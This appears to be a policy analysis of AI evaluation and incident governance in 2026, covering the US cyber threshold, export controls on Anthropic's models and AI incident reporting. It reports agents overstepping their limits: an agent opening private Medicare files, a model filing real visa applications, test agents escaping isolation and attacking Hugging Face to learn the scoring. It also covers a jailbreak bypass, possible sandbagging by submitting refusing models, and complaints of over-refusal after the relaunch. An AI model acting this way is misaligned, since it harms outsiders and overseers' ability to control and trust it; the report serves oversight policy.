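In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate it. The United States, its first chair, stayed involved after the name change. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* described the practices members had agreed on for automated tests and the questions they had not settled.

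The network most recently met in Seoul in July 2026, where members discussed their difficulties in testing agents. That month it also completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable tests. Its most recent joint test of models still seems to be the July 2025 exercise. No model had finished The Last Ones by then, so the institutes have not yet jointly checked whether they would get the same result for a model that can take over a whole computer network.

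## The US classified cyber threshold and two contested releases

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified threshold for AI models' hacking ability. Developers whose models cross it can choose to give the government early access. Ten days after the order, before the threshold existed, Commerce Department action under a different law took Anthropic's two newest models off the market.

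### Who builds the test and who decides

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Other offices have smaller roles.

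| Office | Building the test and the framework | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Shares the lead | Decides |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Shares the lead | Consulted |
| Treasury | Shares the lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| White House science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Consulted | Not named |

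NIST houses CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May. Yet Trump didn't name NIST among the offices that the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

Trump didn't clearly say who applies the threshold to each model. He wrote that the NSA director makes "such a determination" directly after a sentence about where to set the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, interpret this to mean that the director both sets the threshold and applies it. That is probably right, since the order names nobody else to apply it.

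The threshold concerns only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

### Thirty days before the partners

The same departments had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

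The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. A public release on 15 March would then come 44 days after the government could first have had access. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

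Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. A week may be long enough to run a model through a simulated network, which took GPT-6 Astra about two days in the British tests, but it leaves much less time to improve the elicitation and read the transcripts.

Trump also wrote that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This clause covers only Section 3, so it doesn't stop officials from requiring a licence if another law lets them.

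### The Treasury's clearinghouse

In Section 2 of the order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it in July as Gold Eagle. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep them from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that the flaws they report are real, and decide which to repair first. Trump didn't explain in the order why the Treasury should lead this work instead of CISA.

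It became necessary because AI models got good at finding software flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that developers didn't know about in major operating systems and browsers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new model finds 1,000 flaws and programmers can repair 20 a day, or 600 in 30 days. If 50 of the flaws could shut down a hospital or power company and the programmers work in random order, about 20 of those 50 will still be open after 30 days. If somebody sorts the list so that the most dangerous flaws come first, the programmers will have repaired all 50 by then.

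That list would also be very useful to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Ropes & Gray added that courts might later force companies to hand over the vulnerability data they had shared.

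Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. NSPM-11 requires the best frontier models to be made "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It also supports the order by directing defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and AI systems. This matters for the threshold because restricting who may use a dangerous model achieves little if a foreign government can steal it.

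### A framework that only its members have read

The government apparently finished the framework on time, by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official as saying it "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that the White House had no plans to publish it.

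According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that these details were still not public in September.

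On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access that some of its work depends on.

The order lists the subjects the terms of access should cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It doesn't require the NSA to announce which models it has designated, so a developer might know that its model is covered while its customers and competitors don't.

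### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) give the dates of the events that followed.

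| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed partners from the licence for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available to the public again |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreign person could use the models anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't order Anthropic to shut the models down, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days.

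An unnamed US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so the evidence for the order and its legal grounds doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The reasons for the order are much less well documented.

### What the evidence was

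In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

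Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, Amazon's researchers had shown that a user could get past a safeguard, but not that the user gained anything unavailable elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its comparison showed that other models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained, but the same prompts might have unlocked more if someone had kept trying. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The comparison with eight models addresses the first criterion. Anthropic says that the bypass was also narrow, but outsiders have no independent evidence of this.

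The government's own assessment is not public. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this when he testified to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed them to CAISI.

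CAISI has published nothing, which makes Kessler's answer less reassuring. The only account of its view comes from Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers held that view before 12 June, Commerce's abrupt action is hard to explain; otherwise, Commerce acted before its own testers had finished. Safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious flaw, but in that case the department could have asked Anthropic to fix it first.

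Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether officials had requested that Anthropic fix the problem voluntarily, who had prepared the technical evaluations, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The US government also had an earlier chance to find the weakness. In the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic, government testers, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would open up a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass within days of the launch. Testing before release reduces the number of such surprises but can't rule them out, so governments have good reason to agree in advance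 on how they will respond.

### Why the suspension ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker might still get through, but Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse and says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless work. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 restricted routine coding and refused basic biology questions. The suspension also harmed security, because companies that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for two weeks.

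Besides a classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, a large allocation of computing power, and participation in the Treasury's clearinghouse. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Public documents don't show whether the technical fix would have been enough without the promises. An unnamed official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as too weak, which suggests that the fix mattered.

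Lutnick announced that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out using Section 3 to require developers to get approval for their models. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

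### Whether Commerce had the power

Export controls limit what US companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two legal grounds he gave. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

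Commerce was stretching both grounds. It had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including Canadians as well as Russians.

The biggest difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. When a user in Paris sends a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the user receives only the answer. The Commerce bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export in its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress is also considering a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

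Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. A foreign company can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But a similar argument applies to ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of slow and difficult copying doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

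The legal case for the letter therefore looks weak, but that made little practical difference. Anthropic obeyed the same day. One of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Disputes like this one may end before a court working at normal speed can decide them.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI handled GPT-5.6 differently. It showed the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while the framework was unfinished. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes a request, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the limited release "government-mandated". "Request" fits OpenAI's own words better, though OpenAI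 agreed while its main competitor's models were offline.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the limited release lasted two weeks. The release followed the sequence in Section 3 quite closely, with government access first, trusted partners next and the public last. It ended about three weeks before officials completed the framework.

GPT-6 Astra was an obvious candidate for designation, since UK AISI's results leave little doubt about its hacking ability. OpenAI released it with limited cyber functions in September, after the framework was complete. But the published parts of the US scheme don't show whether the NSA designated Astra, which agencies tested it or how long they had access to it. The order doesn't require either side to announce a review, and officials were still keeping the framework secret when Astra came out.

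The limits on its cyber functions do not show that the government intervened either. Officials may have asked for them, as they asked for the gradual release of GPT-5.6, or OpenAI may have chosen them itself, as Anthropic did when it put strong cyber safeguards on Fable 5 before Commerce sent any letter. The public has the Fable 5 order, its legal grounds and sworn testimony from an official because the process broke down, whereas almost nothing becomes public when the process works as intended.

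### Whether the threshold should be secret

A secret test is harder to cheat on, because developers can't train their models on the answers. Some questions might also depend on flaws that only the NSA knows about, and publishing those questions would tell attackers where to look.

These arguments for hiding the questions apply less well to the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could try to stay just below it, for example by making a model slightly worse at hacking. That would not be a problem if it made the model less dangerous, but the developer might instead hide the ability by submitting a version that refuses difficult tasks.

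Companies that submit models often may also be able to work out the secret threshold. Suppose a developer's own 100-point hacking test ranks its models much as the NSA's test would. Even if officials answer only "covered" or "not covered", seven well-chosen submissions could locate the threshold to within a point, because each answer halves the range. No company would train seven models just for this, but a large one could learn much the same over a few years of normal releases. A small company submitting its first model would have no earlier answers to learn from. Ropes & Gray similarly notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered.

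De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, but suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the tests classified. The government has done this for decades with export controls. It published the encryption key length or computer performance at which the rules applied, so that companies knew their obligations, but not how it assessed the dangers.

The comparison is helpful but inexact, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, whereas a model's hacking score depends on its tools, its token limit and the testers' skill. A published threshold would probably have to describe a task, such as taking over a protected company network without help. That would still tell developers and the public far more than they know now.

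### One agency as author and judge

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

Mistakes are likely even if everyone is honest. Suppose the NSA designated any model that took over a simulated network in at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be wrongly designated 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would be missed 17% of the time. An outside reviewer would see that ten runs are too few and could say so without revealing anything about the network.

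The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take more time and resources.

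The proposal would deal well with technical errors but would do less about pressure from above, because these centres depend on government sponsors and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer was wrong about an important American model. The NSA also spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a flaw that a new model finds could be useful to the agency until someone repairs it.

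The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This seems the easiest improvement, because such criteria would contain no secrets about hacking. They would also make favouritism harder. Early access to the best model is valuable to a business, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned that government involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict with the Pentagon when Commerce sent its letter. No public evidence links the letter to the conflict, but Commerce could have answered the suspicion of a link if it had published its criteria and findings.

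### How voluntary it is

According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The scheme could also miss foreign models. A Chinese company has little reason to submit a model to an American intelligence agency, and Ropes & Gray expects that developers in friendly countries might face objections at home if they did so.

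Levi and colleagues point out that the order contains no penalty for companies that stay out, though staying out might make it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other companies' models. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he testified that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

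Kessler's remark is better evidence than the suspension that developers face consequences for refusing, because Anthropic had not refused anything. It had let the government test its safeguards before release, and says it worked with officials for weeks while they developed the approach behind the order. Other developers could reasonably conclude from its experience that cooperating would not protect them either.

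A developer that takes part may have to wait up to 30 days, but it can plan for the delay. Anthropic lost only 19 days with Fable 5, but it had no warning and customers had already started to rely on the model. Most large companies would probably choose the delay, which is why Conner describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. However, the tools Kessler mentioned work only on companies within reach of US law, and they can't be used to recall an open-weight model that people have already copied.

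The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's order doesn't define a covered frontier model, provide new money, or make clear which organisations have the resources to build the test. Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, as several bills and drafts would. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress sets out in law and that is based on technical facts. Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

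For now the NSA has the classified test, and Commerce has shown it can take a model off the market. Kessler testified that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, so Commerce could send another without first asking the NSA whether the model is over the threshold.

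## Incidents: the Super Intelligence Force and the reporting of AI failures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting public health data in Australia opened files that were not public. OpenAI took almost two months to notice and another month to tell the Australian government. Several similar cases became public that autumn, many of them weeks or months after they happened. By December the Australian government and the Trump administration were both working on reporting systems, but neither had made reporting a legal requirement.

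### What tests miss

Evaluators can only test for behaviour they have thought of, and probably none had tested whether a model would submit real visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

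Tests also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in one run out of 10,000. Evaluators who watch 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run the agent ten million times, it will overstep about 1,000 times.

Reports of real events can fill some of this gap. Hoefer argues that collecting them would show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures, and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. The collection would also give risk assessors some of the historical data they lacked when they assessed AI's effect on critical infrastructure in 2024.

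### What a report has to contain

Agencies need a shared definition of an incident before they can count incidents. On 16 October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guide defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

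"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a malicious email hijacks an agent, as in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident, because somebody gave the instruction. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The visa applications look like a control incident but not a cybersecurity one, while the Australian case looks like both.

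The definition still leaves developers to judge which actions were "significant" and which limits were implicit. The agencies left a common severity score for later work. It's also unclear how to count incidents. Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications, which could count as one incident or 20.

Investigators need evidence that ordinary software doesn't produce. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to keep the model's weights, its logs and records of any actions that a safeguard blocked. The logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. People should check the main facts, and so should models from a different family than the one that caused the incident. Before restarting, the developer should verify that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by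 replaying it. A voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it got into.

A report also needs three dates: when the event happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected. Hoefer illustrates this with another Anthropic case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before detection.

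Even good reports can mislead if nobody knows how much the agents were used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers report 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next. If their agents did one million tasks in the first year and four million in the second, the reported rate fell from 10 per million to 5. If developers also noticed only a quarter of incidents in the first year but half in the second, the true rate fell from 40 per million to 10, even though the number of reports doubled. None of the public US plans seems to include asking developers for the number of tasks.

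NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, and to study what AI incident reports should include (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). The slides from its May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish reporting (a formal notice to a designated authority) from information sharing (a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments). Developers can share a lot of information without informing the victim of an incident.

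### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent accessed three Australian government websites, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It collected public information and opened private files of general data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The data was not sensitive, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor and was more concerned about how long OpenAI took to report it.

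Documents that officials gave to parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), make it possible to divide the delay into parts. The breach happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to the email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
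| Total | 19 June to 10 September | 83 |

There are 84 days between the American date of the breach and the Australian date of the email, but this count mixes time zones. The split is approximate because OpenAI may have known slightly before 12 August. It has said that it found the breach in August while checking for misaligned model activity.

About two-thirds of the delay therefore came before OpenAI detected the breach. If OpenAI had told the government within 24 hours of finding it, Australia would still have waited 55 days. Faster detection depends on better monitoring, which a reporting deadline doesn't guarantee. A deadline that starts at discovery could even discourage a company from looking for breaches.

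The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI only had to send a message. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach. When OpenAI wrote, it used a general public inbox, and several more days passed before the message reached Australia's cyber security centre. Albanese said Altman had acknowledged problems with the company's protocols. But the Australian government also needed a reporting address monitored by the officials who handle such incidents.

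A parliamentary committee on AI, formed in August, took up the case. In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to its members, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon also told the committee that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting.

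The committee sent Albanese early advice on 12 October rather than a final report. It concluded that the breach showed that Australian data needs stronger protection. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The independent experts could shorten both parts of the delay, since they might notice an incident themselves and would not need the company's permission to report it.

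The government ran its own rapid review, which involved the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although some headlines announced mandatory reporting. Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would mandate a proper way to notify the government, but the deadline for notification was still unclear.

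Australia also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and is considering a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. At present, OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and the federal police told the committee that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### When testing endangers the public

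OpenAI's agents caused a more serious incident in July 2026, while the company was testing their hacking ability. They escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, a research non-profit, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

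The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That the victim knew first is a good reason for developers to give outsiders a way to report strange activity to them, as the three US agencies also recommend.

Government testers can lose control of agents too. In UK AISI's own runs that July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

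These cases have a common cause. To find out how dangerous a model is, evaluators often turn off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack something. If the barriers around the test fail, the public is exposed to the model in its most dangerous form. The visa applications show that even a test of an office task can expose the public if the model can reach the real system.

If governments stopped such testing, they would learn less about the models, and attackers would still get similarly capable models later. But a test that can affect outsiders needs the same preparation as any other dangerous experiment. The three agencies advise testers to limit an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also want leaders to accept the risk before a run begins.

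Reporting rules that apply only to released models would have missed all of these test incidents. Government testers should also have to report incidents they cause. Under the October guidance, developers send voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA, but both agencies also test models, so another body would have to review any incidents the two agencies cause.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It is a temporary task force of senior officials that reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel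 office.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the Force's charter based on press reports. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Force will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, water and biosecurity. Its report to Trump must cover civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation as well as the dangers of AI. Under the charter, the Force will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards.

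The Force will first review the current ways of reporting incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

The Force's leaders made demands before the report was finished. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated". They don't seem to have cited a law requiring developers to comply. Developers may comply anyway, because the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a model off the market at a day's notice.

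The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan reports that the 120 days started then, so they end on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules.

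On 12 November Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The members also discussed how to get power companies, banks and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor for attacks and share information about them was due to expire in December. If it does, companies will lose some of their legal protection while the Force is asking them to share more information.

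As of 4 December, the Force does not seem to have published its report, the science advisers' study or Michael's reporting system. The report was not due until February, but after two months developers still had no official form or deadline for the immediate disclosure that the Force had demanded.

### Prosecutors, the accord and the channel to China

The Justice Department created its own task force by a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, prevent them from interfering with each other, and recommend priorities. It will also be the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force, coordinate the department's AI lawsuits, and develop guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance measures.

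The Super Intelligence Force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the Force's approval, and none of the six functions requires developers to report incidents. Prosecutors can already issue subpoenas, so a frank incident report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. The memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It's less clear what prosecutors would do about an AI agent that broke into a system without anyone instructing it to.

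The White House Accord, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, focuses more on preventing incidents than on reporting them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

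On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

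An auditor could check whether a company had reported all its incidents, which no government agency can easily do. But the public doesn't know whether the auditors will have to look for unreported incidents or tell the government about them. The accord has no legal force, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

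The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the accompanying talks. The channel could matter a great deal if an American agent attacked a Chinese network by accident, because Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. However, it puts no duty on developers, and there is no public sign that either government can require the other to report anything. It would also help only if officials knew about the incident in time, and in the Medicare case OpenAI would have had nothing to tell them for 54 days.

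### Whether the Force has the right people

The day after Trump's announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The Force needs cooperation from the infrastructure owners CISA works with, but none of the Force's four leaders comes from CISA or Homeland Security.

The criticism looked weaker 11 days later, when CISA, the NSA and NIST published the October guidance together. The Force is also supposed to coordinate with Homeland Security. But CISA still has a limited part in the new reporting. It receives the cyber incident reports that the law already requires, but the guidance directs voluntary reports about uninstructed agents to CAISI and the NSA. If an agent damaged a water company's systems, CISA might hear about the damage from the company while the developer's explanation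 went to the other two agencies. Michael could fix this by sending every report to all three.

The complaint about expertise is harder to judge. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He has cited the commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. His experience is useful for designing disclosure rules, because financial regulators also depend on companies to report their own problems. It is less useful for deciding whether a developer's explanation of an agent's behaviour is true.

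The Force has asked the president's science advisers for help, and it can draw on CAISI and the NSA. But better-qualified leaders would not end the shortage of technical staff. A year earlier, the think tank CNAS (2025) warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. If an agency receives a thousand pages of logs and has no one who can read them, it has to rely on the developer's summary.

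Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have criticized the Force. Trahan complained that it lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The results published so far don't settle the question, since the most useful document came from the three agencies and the practices it describes are voluntary.

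### Making reports compulsory

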